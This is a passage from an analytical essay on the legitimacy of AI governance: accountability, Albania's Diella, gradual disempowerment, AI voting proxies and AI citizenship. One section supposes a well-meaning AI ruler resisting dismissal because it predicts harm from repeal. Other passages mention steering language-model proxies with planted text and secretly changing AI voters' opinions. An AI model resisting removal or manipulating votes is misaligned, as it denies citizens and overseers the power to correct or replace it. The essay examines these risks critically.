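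He adds that it is not enough for people to be able to understand an algorithm in principle. If a town must consult its residents before changing a law, but holds the meeting somewhere they can reach only by helicopter, it has not really consulted them, even though everyone is free to attend. Learning enough computer science to follow a welfare algorithm may be just as impractical for the people whose benefits depend on it. Those who have the means to learn often have little reason to, because the algorithm will never be applied to them.

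So far this supports Danaher. But Chomanski then compares algorithms with real human decision-makers, using stories about a Queen Oona who tries criminal cases. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence impartially and explains her verdict clearly, but a more realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. The realistic Oona then gets an adviser, a sage who judges guilt better than she does but never gives reasons. Independent auditors find that the sage's advice makes Oona's verdicts more accurate, and that they would be more accurate still if she always deferred to the sage.

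Chomanski thinks we should welcome each step. We would be glad if Oona developed an instinct for guilt that she could not put into words, so we should be equally glad if she reached the same accuracy by deferring to the sage, or to an algorithm. We may also give up little clarity about how decisions are made. In one study of bail, judges said they considered many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Chomanski concludes that voters may lose little from government by algorithm, since most don't know how their government makes decisions now.

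This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only machines are opaque. But a judge's stated reasons can be useful even if they aren't why she ruled as she did. If she writes that a man has no ties to the town, his lawyer can show an appeal court that his children go to school there. The bail study is itself an example of outsiders finding faults in judges' decisions.

The stories also leave out the power to overrule or dismiss a ruler, which Queen Oona's subjects lack in all of them, whether or not she explains herself. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, observes that discussion of algorithmic accountability has concentrated on the algorithms and their opacity. Chomanski's comparison shows that an opaque adviser can be better than a biased queen, but not that her subjects should be content with having no one to appeal to. Auditors also need an independent way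 to find out who was guilty before they can say how often verdicts were right, and there is no such way to find out whether a tax is fair.

Even a clear explanation of an AI system's decision may not help people judge whether the decision was justified. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* discusses explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. An immigration system might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit if she had had more money in the bank. That tells her what to do, but not whether the rule is reasonable. Pamuk warns that such explanations can increase the state's power over people. Parents who want a child back from state care would have little choice but to follow an algorithm's advice to move house or seek treatment, whether or not the advice made sense to them.

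Publishing the technical details mainly helps the specialists who can read them. Pamuk would rather have the government justify the system as a whole, by explaining in plain language how it distributes benefits and burdens and why this meets standards the public has settled politically. An elected government could do this for a welfare algorithm. An AI ruler could also write an excellent justification of its laws, but it would be applying standards it had chosen itself, not ones the public had settled.

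### Can a machine owe anyone an explanation?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties the government owes the public. A minister who hides her reasons for closing a hospital, for example, wrongs the patients because she owed them an explanation. But algorithms don't seem to have duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that anyone who thinks government by algorithm is illegitimate needs new reasons.

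An AI system's inability to owe duties does not excuse AI rule. A river that floods a village breaks no duty to the villagers, but they don't have to obey the river, whereas they would have to obey an AI ruler. When people get power over others, they normally get duties to them as well. Suppose a court had to appoint someone to manage an orphan's inheritance and chose an investment program, which lost the money and could not explain why. The program would have broken no duty, but that would not excuse the court, which should have appointed someone who could owe duties to the child.

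If Volkov is right that an algorithm cannot owe citizens an explanation, the wrong may therefore lie in the decision to put one in charge. Citizens would still have a claim to an explanation, but against the people who installed the algorithm. Danaher did not make this argument, so AI rule can still be illegitimate even if Volkov is right that Danaher's argument is incomplete.

A defender of AI rule could reply that duties are only a means of protecting people. A seat belt has no duties to its wearer, yet it protects her better than a friend's promise to drive carefully. If an AI's laws reliably protected everyone's interests, citizens might not mind that it had no duties to them. This reply is weaker when the protection fails. A driver injured because her seat belt failed can sue the manufacturer, and people harmed by an AI's laws would need some equivalent.

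*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) takes a stricter view. It holds that engineers can make a system answerable by logging its outputs and inspecting how it reaches them, but that accountability requires a person or human institution that somebody can punish, remove or overrule. Its reason is that authorization is a relationship between human beings, not that people judge better. This seems too quick as a claim about every possible machine, because an AI that understood promises and kept them might be able to owe people things. But a country would need to know that an AI had this ability before giving it power, and an AI could talk convincingly about its duties without having any.

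Legislators could impose legal duties on an AI system, as they have done with companies, which pay fines and keep contracts even though they are not people. But legal duties work for companies because a company has money to lose and its directors and shareholders mind losing it.

### What would it mean to punish an AI?

Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability because without them an actor is only volunteering information. The consequences may be informal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but their reports often get results, and bad publicity can end a politician's career.

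Most of these punishments would mean little to an AI system. A prison sentence would not deprive it of anything, and a fine would take money from the hospitals it ran. It might care about its reputation only when distrust made its policies harder to carry out. An AI that meant well would not need the threat of punishment anyway.

But elections also replace officials who mean well but are not good enough. Citizens would need the same power over an AI that sincerely misjudged how much pain a later retirement age would cause. They could have engineers retrain it, restore an earlier version or switch to another system. These remedies would be worthwhile even if they didn't hurt the AI. Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence, and blocking one bad law would be far less disruptive than replacing the lawmaker.

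An AI with good intentions could have good reasons to resist dismissal. Suppose citizens want to dismiss it because of an unpopular tax, and it predicts that repealing the tax will cause 2,000 deaths. A human prime minister who has lost an election may believe the same thing, but she leaves office anyway, partly because the police and the civil service will take orders from her successor the next morning. If the AI ran the police and the civil service, removing it might require its cooperation. A reliable way to dismiss it would have to work through people and equipment outside its control.

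An AI could promise to step down whenever most people wanted it to. But if citizens could rely on that promise, they would still hold ultimate power, as they would over a Landru they could dismiss at any time.

### Would it be enough to punish the makers?

The people who build an AI can be held to account for it, since they can lose their jobs or go to prison. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes treating public agencies and private firms as agents of the public when they design or run algorithms that affect people's rights. They decide which errors to tolerate and which criteria to use, while the public usually sees only the results. In October 2026, an OpenAI executive appeared at a hearing in Australia to answer for a breach by an AI agent, a program that acts on its own. A log could show what the agent had done, but only someone from the company could promise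 to do things differently and be punished for breaking that promise.

In an earlier case, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as "robodebt", from 2016 to claim money back from welfare recipients. Many of the debts were wrong. People who received the demands collected their stories on a website and brought a class action, which the government settled for about A$1.2 billion. An ombudsman and a parliamentary committee also investigated. These efforts were slow and did not prevent the harm, but the people who forced the government to answer did not need the system's permission.

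Holding an AI's makers responsible would be harder if the AI made the law. Courts can estimate what a false debt cost someone, but they would struggle to set the damages a company owed after its AI raised the retirement age, because people disagree about whether that was a mistake. The court would also be applying laws that the AI had written and could change.

Making people responsible for an AI's decisions also tends to give them control over those decisions. Suppose a country makes the AI's 40 engineers personally liable for bad laws. Sensible engineers would read every law before the AI issued it and block any they considered too risky. They would then be governing without having been elected. If the law forbade them to interfere, they would be liable for decisions they could neither foresee nor prevent. Danaher sees a similar problem. If the real power lies with the people who program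 a system, the threat is an epistocracy of programmers, which is no more legitimate than other kinds.

The usual compromise is to have a person approve each decision. The legal scholar Michael Livermore warns in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, that this can leave only the appearance of human control. An official who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so she can be blamed for a mistake she had little chance of catching.

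Livermore thinks the greater loss is friction, since officials in a liberal democracy argue with their superiors, demand reasons and delay orders they think are wrong. Software carries out its orders at once, so automating a government could give more power to the few people who direct it. An AI ruler might build in disagreement, for example by having several systems argue about each law. But citizens have sometimes relied on an official to disobey, and they could not ask the system that lost the argument to do that.

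### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella to parliament as the minister for public procurement. Until then it had been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician answers for it.

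Diella's powers are also smaller than its title suggests. Livermore describes a plan for Diella to award all government supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, but MIR Online notes that people would keep a role in procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice, gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into the process. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that he also promised losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. If he keeps that promise, they would have evidence they could take to court.

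Diella has already led to a lawsuit. The actor Anila Bisha provided its face and voice, and bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026) reports her claim that the government used them without permission. She says her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania, and she has asked a court to suspend Diella as minister pending a ruling. Tirana Times lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, a state-owned company, the national information agency and Rama, but not Diella, which it would have been pointless to sue.

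The information agency, AKSHI, also built Diella. 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* reports that the agency is under investigation for rigged tenders. The website ODINT says prosecutors placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest in December 2025. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. These are allegations. Startmag reports that Rama has defended the agency, saying its digital services ended queues and cut costs.

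If the charges are true, they show that it helps little that an AI minister can't take bribes if the people who build it can, though they don't show that Diella favoured anyone. Prosecutors, a court, journalists and an opposition party have all been able to question the project, and none of them owes its position to Diella. Albania has therefore tested an AI system with a minister's title only within an ordinary system of accountability.

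### Strikes, taxes and soldiers

Citizens can put pressure on a government without voting. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed a new government, and the elected ministers fled. The trade unions called a general strike, many civil servants refused to follow orders, and the coup collapsed within days.

An AI ruler would face the same pressure for as long as it needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. A strike could stop it from running trains or collecting rubbish, so compromising could help it carry out its policies, even though a strike could not frighten it. Under restricted suffrage, citizens who failed the exam would have this power too. Governments have sometimes granted the vote to people whose help they needed. Near the end of the First World War, Britain extended it to almost all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19.

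In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people partly because they depend on them, and that AI could slowly end this dependence, so that ordinary people lose power without anyone seizing it. If machines did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from the companies that owned them. If machines did most of the policing and fighting, it would not have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

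Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending provide 60 percent of a government's revenue. If a third of taxpayers refused to pay, the government would lose 20 percent of its income, which few governments could ignore. If automation reduced that share to 6 percent, the government would lose 2 percent of its income from the same protest.

Critics of the paper doubt that this would happen if AI systems did what their users wanted. People would have capable AI advisers to warn them that they were losing influence and to help them organise. They might also keep some economic power by owning shares in the machines. And a government may still serve its people when it doesn't need their taxes, as Norway's has done with its oil revenue. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so its voters could insist on a share.

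The critics' reply is therefore more persuasive for a country that still holds elections. The loss of leverage that Kulveit and his colleagues describe comes from automation, whoever governs. Voters who foresaw this loss could tax the machines or require the army to keep human soldiers, whereas citizens under AI rule could only ask for such measures. Votes would still be an imperfect safeguard, because an election changes the government only if the people or machines with the weapons respect the result.

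Even in an economy that still needs human workers, strikes are a poor substitute for elections. A general strike can close hospitals and cut off electricity, which is too much harm to cause over an ordinary bad law. Strikes also give people very unequal power. Five hundred power-station engineers could force an AI ruler to negotiate within a day, but even five million pensioners could not, because they have no work to withhold.

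## Do the differences disappear if AI systems act as citizens' proxies or become citizens?

An artificial sovereign differs from a well-informed citizen in that it is a machine and comes from outside the polity. We can find out which difference an objection depends on by changing one at a time. If each citizen keeps one vote and a machine casts it, the power stays inside the polity. If AI systems join the polity with interests of their own, some voters are machines, but all of them are members.

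### A senator for every citizen

An AI proxy votes on behalf of one citizen according to a model of that citizen's views. The best-known version is César Hidalgo's plan for personal bots. In his talk *A bold idea to replace politicians* (Hidalgo 2018), he argues that direct democracy fails because people lack time and attention rather than ways to communicate. One recent US Congress considered more than 9,000 bills and passed more than 300 laws. Under Hidalgo's plan, each citizen's software agent could read every bill, which would create a senate with as many senators as citizens.

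A citizen would give her agent data such as her reading habits, social media posts or psychological test results. She would then choose an algorithm from an open marketplace to predict how she would vote on each bill. She could let the agent vote by itself, make it ask her every time, or choose something in between. Hidalgo adds in *Augmented Democracy* that she could correct wrong predictions, switch algorithms and withdraw her data whenever she liked. To prevent one company from controlling the system, citizens would keep their data with different providers, as they do with email.

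Hidalgo proposes only unofficial experiments with non-binding results, but Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, wants the agents to pass the laws. Lavi admits that this is almost paradoxical, because the people in power would have to set up the system and then step aside.

Hidalgo points out that if every agent copied the votes of its owner's representative in Congress, the result would be today's system, so any difference from that system depends on how the agents decide to vote.

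### How often would a proxy get your vote wrong?

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested how well language models predict people's political choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six models on data from half of the volunteers. Each training example paired a person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning with a choice that person had made. The models then predicted the other half's choices, using only those five characteristics to describe each person.

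The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time and the next best 70.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The researchers also used a harder baseline, the "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers compared one of Lula's policies with one that wasn't his, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model at least 80 percent. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 such comparisons. When both policies came from the same programme, the rule makes no prediction, and the models were right between 65 and 77 percent of the time.

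A model could beat the bundle rule without using any information about the individual, because some policies are popular with nearly everyone. It could learn which ones from the first half of the volunteers and then do well on the second half. In line with this, leaving out some of the personal details made little difference to how well the models estimated the whole group's preferences.

A proxy as accurate as the best model would vote against its owner's wishes on about 70 of every 300 laws. The six models are old, and newer ones may do better. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the study's lead author, repeats the results without testing newer models.

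A proxy that knew more about its owner should also do better. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, cite a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues in which a language model read long interviews with people and then predicted their survey answers. The model matched about 69 percent of their answers, and the people themselves gave the same answers two weeks later only about 81 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85 percent accuracy reported for the experiment. Many of the questions had more than two options, so the 69 percent match isn't a worse result than the one from Brazil. The people's inconsistency suggests that no proxy could be right every time, because people change their minds or answer carelessly.

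### When some people are easier to predict

In a large electorate, random errors by the proxies would rarely change the result. If 60 percent of citizens support a law and every proxy has a 77 percent chance of voting as its citizen would, about 55 percent of the proxies will vote for the law, and it will still pass.

Errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between groups. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals better than conservatives, and people with a university education better than those without. Suppose that 520,000 conservatives support a law and 480,000 liberals oppose it. If proxies are right 70 percent of the time for conservatives and 80 percent for liberals, about 460,000 proxies will vote for the law and 540,000 against, so it will fail although most citizens want it.

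If a proxy is right with probability a, it adds an average of a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 votes to its owner's side. In the example, that is 0.6 votes for each liberal and 0.4 for each conservative, so a liberal has 1.5 times as much influence as a conservative. The law gives everyone one vote, but the errors produce something like plural voting, without requiring anyone to pass an exam or defend the difference in public.

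Someone could also manipulate many proxies at once. Gudiño-Rosero studied attacks in which a participant's comment contains text meant to steer a language model's summary of a group's views. Attacks that sounded rational or procedural worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. Proxies that read every bill might be vulnerable to similar attacks, since whoever drafted a bill could write it to influence them. The same sentence might mislead millions of proxies, whereas a lobbyist who wants to mislead human voters has to reach them through many newspapers and conversations.

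### What you want and what you would want if you knew more

Suppose a nurse opposes a nuclear power station near her town, and her proxy predicts that she would support it if she had read the evidence. If she can overrule the proxy, it can tell her this and show her the evidence, but she can still vote no. A proxy whose job is to represent an informed version of her will vote yes. The simulated oracle makes a similar correction for the public as a whole, while this proxy would make it for one person at a time and cast that person's vote.

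The nurse can point out when a proxy gets her actual opinion wrong, but if it predicts what she would think if she were informed, her protest may only seem to confirm that she is uninformed. Researchers could test predictions of informed opinion by teaching a random sample of citizens about nuclear power and comparing their new opinions with the predictions. Deliberative polls already teach people in this way. A cross-section of the public hears competing arguments and discusses them, and pollsters ask for its opinions before and after. But Revel and Pénigaud stress that people's preferences depend on the options they see and how the question is framed. The nurse might reach one conclusion after a week with engineers and another after a week with people who had lived through an accident, so someone would have to decide which week counted as informing her.

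A right to overrule the proxy is worth little if nobody has time to use it. Checking its votes on 9,000 bills at five minutes each would take 750 hours, or about an hour a day for the two years of a Congress. Most people would check a few bills they cared about and leave the rest to the proxy. That may be reasonable, since they now leave nearly all bills to politicians. But the proxy should at least warn its owner when it is unsure or when a bill would affect her greatly.

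### Should the predictions ever bind?

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to binding proxies even if they are accurate. They argue that:

1. Citizens cannot develop civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine.
2. Proxies treat people's preferences as fixed, whereas people change their minds when they deal with opponents face to face.
3. People who lose a vote need a fair and transparent reason to accept the result.
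4. Proxies may think more alike than the people they represent, and they won't come up with the new ideas that active citizens do.

How much participation citizens would lose depends on what the proxies replace. Hidalgo's agents would do the work of legislators, so a woman who now votes once every four years would participate no less if she kept voting and occasionally corrected her proxy. She would participate much less if the proxy also chose the government for her. But legislators also bargain over a bill's wording, and public meetings can change citizens' minds. A landlord who hears from tenants at a meeting, for example, may end up supporting a rent law he had opposed. Hidalgo replies that politicians could keep rewriting a bill until enough proxies supported it. That would produce compromises, but it wouldn't give the landlord a reason to go to the meeting.

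The point about losers seems too strong for proxies that citizens can overrule. If officials count the proxies' votes and the majority wins, the rule is as transparent as it is now. The losers might still doubt whether the winning votes really reflected the choices of the citizens they were cast for. That doubt would be much more serious if proxies voted as people would if they were informed, because some would then vote against what their owners say they want.

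Revel and Pénigaud imagine replacing elections with an AI system that infers what the public wants. They compare it to Multivac, a computer in a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov that interviews one citizen and then decides who should govern. They object that nobody could check whether a language model had given all citizens' views equal weight, an objection that resembles Christiano's demand for visible equality. They also warn that a system said to express the people's will perfectly would leave no room for opposition, because anyone who disagreed with it would appear to disagree with the people.

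Gudiño-Rosero adds that people who trust their proxies may stop trying to understand what they are voting for, and that an authoritarian government could use the proxies' data to monitor and control citizens. Even if ballots stay secret, a proxy's profile could reveal how a citizen would vote on almost anything. Lavi answers that many people already share their politics online and may no longer need anonymity once power is widely distributed. But people choose what they share, and a woman who posts about housing may have good reasons to hide her views on abortion from her employer or her husband. The thesis recommends that citizens control their own models and data. It also suggests modelling elected representatives from their public records instead, to help people understand politics rather than to make decisions.

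### Could an AI system be a citizen?

A proxy has no vote of its own. The political theorists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg consider when an AI system should have one, in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?* (2022). They propose two conditions:

1. The polity's decisions must affect the system in a relevant way, or the system must be subject to the polity's laws.
2. The system must be a moral patient or an agent. A moral patient matters for its own sake because it is conscious or can feel. An agent, in their sense, can make choices in response to legal rules.

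Democratic theorists usually discuss only the first condition, which isn't enough. A ban on dumping waste affects a river, but nobody thinks the river should vote. The part of the second condition that matters depends on why people should have a say. If the reason is to protect their interests, the system must have interests that a law could harm. If the reason is that they have to obey the law, the system must be able to understand and follow it, and might not need feelings.

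Neither condition requires good judgement, so the argument for including AI systems is quite different from the argument for letting them rule. An AI system that suffered when the government cut its power supply would have a claim to vote even if it understood economics badly. A system that was neither a patient nor an agent would have no claim, however brilliant it was.

It would be hard to tell which systems qualify for citizenship. Developers can train a system to report suffering, and its reports may be convincing even if it feels nothing. Developers might also be able to choose a system's real interests. A power company could build a thousand systems that sincerely wanted cheap electricity and then ask for a thousand votes.

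If some AI systems did qualify as citizens, each would have a claim to one vote. Mill's argument about partners would also apply to them, so one with excellent judgement might deserve extra votes. But this would be ordinary epistocracy, and it would face the usual objections. Giving an AI citizen five votes would rank it above its human fellow citizens, so defenders could no longer say that the AI's power left all citizens equal to one another. Estlund's ban on invidious comparisons among citizens would also apply. Extra votes would therefore be harder to justify for an AI system that was a citizen than for one that was not.

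### Seven doublings

Equal votes create a different problem. Suppose a country has one million human citizens, admits 10,000 AI members, and gives everyone one vote. If the human population stays the same while the AI population doubles every year by copying, and every copy gets a vote, AI voters would outnumber human voters after seven years.

| Years | AI members | AI share of votes | Humans the AI members need for a majority if they vote together |
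|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 14% | 42% |
| 6 | 640,000 | 39% | 18% |
| 7 | 1,280,000 | 56% | None |
| 10 | 10,240,000 | 91% | None |

After seven doublings, the AI members outnumber the humans and can win any election without human votes. They could dominate politics sooner, since after six doublings they need the support of fewer than one human in five to win.

Human groups also grow at different rates, and democracies accept the results. But a child takes about 18 years to become a voter and may grow up to reject her parents' politics. A copy of an AI system could be ready to vote the day after someone made it, and at first it would probably agree with the original about everything, so anyone who could pay for the hardware could in effect buy votes.

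Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe the underlying problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Software is quick and cheap to copy, so population changes that take humans centuries could take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. Their numbers would strengthen their collective claims, and if they kept multiplying, no amount of public assistance could support them all. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, they say that rights such as reproductive freedom would need to be adapted for AI systems.

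Shulman and Bostrom look for compromises under which humans and digital minds could both do well. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, humans might live comfortably on 0.01 percent of its resources. But political power is harder to share this way, because people with 0.01 percent of the votes would almost never decide an election.

A country could divide each original system's vote among its copies, so that after seven doublings each of the 128 systems would have 1/128 of a vote. This works well if votes are evidence about the right answer, because identical copies make the same mistakes and their agreement adds no evidence. But if votes protect interests, it works badly, because a law that made all 128 suffer would cause 128 times as much suffering as a law that made one suffer. Copies with different experiences might also come to disagree.

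AI members could also be limited to a fifth of all votes. After ten doublings, they would share the equivalent of 250,000 human votes, and one human vote would be worth about 41 of theirs. The cap would protect the humans, but it is plural voting based on what kind of being a voter is, and unlike a voter exam, it gives AI members no way to qualify for more votes. Making copies wait 18 years to vote would only delay the problem.

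Limiting the number of copies seems fairer, because every existing member could then have an equal vote, and systems that were never created have no grounds for complaint. But the limit would restrict existing members' freedom to reproduce, and doing that to a human minority because of how its children might vote would be terrible. The limit would be easier to defend if AI members didn't mind it, and if the country adopted it before admitting any of them.

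### Which objections are about outsiders?

| Earlier objection | Proxy the citizen can overrule | Proxy for her informed self | AI members with equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decider has no standing | Removed, since it acts for her | Remains when it votes against her | Removed |
| The decider doesn't live under the laws | Removed, since she does | Remains when it votes against her | Removed if the laws can harm it |
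| Some citizens have more power than others | Removed if proxies are equally accurate | Remains, since it corrects some people more than others | Removed unless some members get extra votes |
| The people don't authorize their own laws | Remains if she rarely checks its votes | Remains | Removed, though humans may become a minority |
| Citizens can't dismiss the decider | Removed | Remains unless she can switch it off | Voters can still dismiss the government |
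| Whoever controls the software gains power | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The objections about standing and shared burdens disappear when an AI system acts for a citizen or becomes one, so they are mainly about outsiders. But it still matters that the system is a machine. A human expert acting as proxy for someone's informed self would also wrong her by casting her vote against her will, but could not do this to millions of people at once. Making AI systems citizens doesn't remove the danger of someone controlling their software, and copying them makes it worse. After the number of AI members had doubled seven times, an engineer who could secretly change their opinions would control 56 percent of the votes without persuading anyone.
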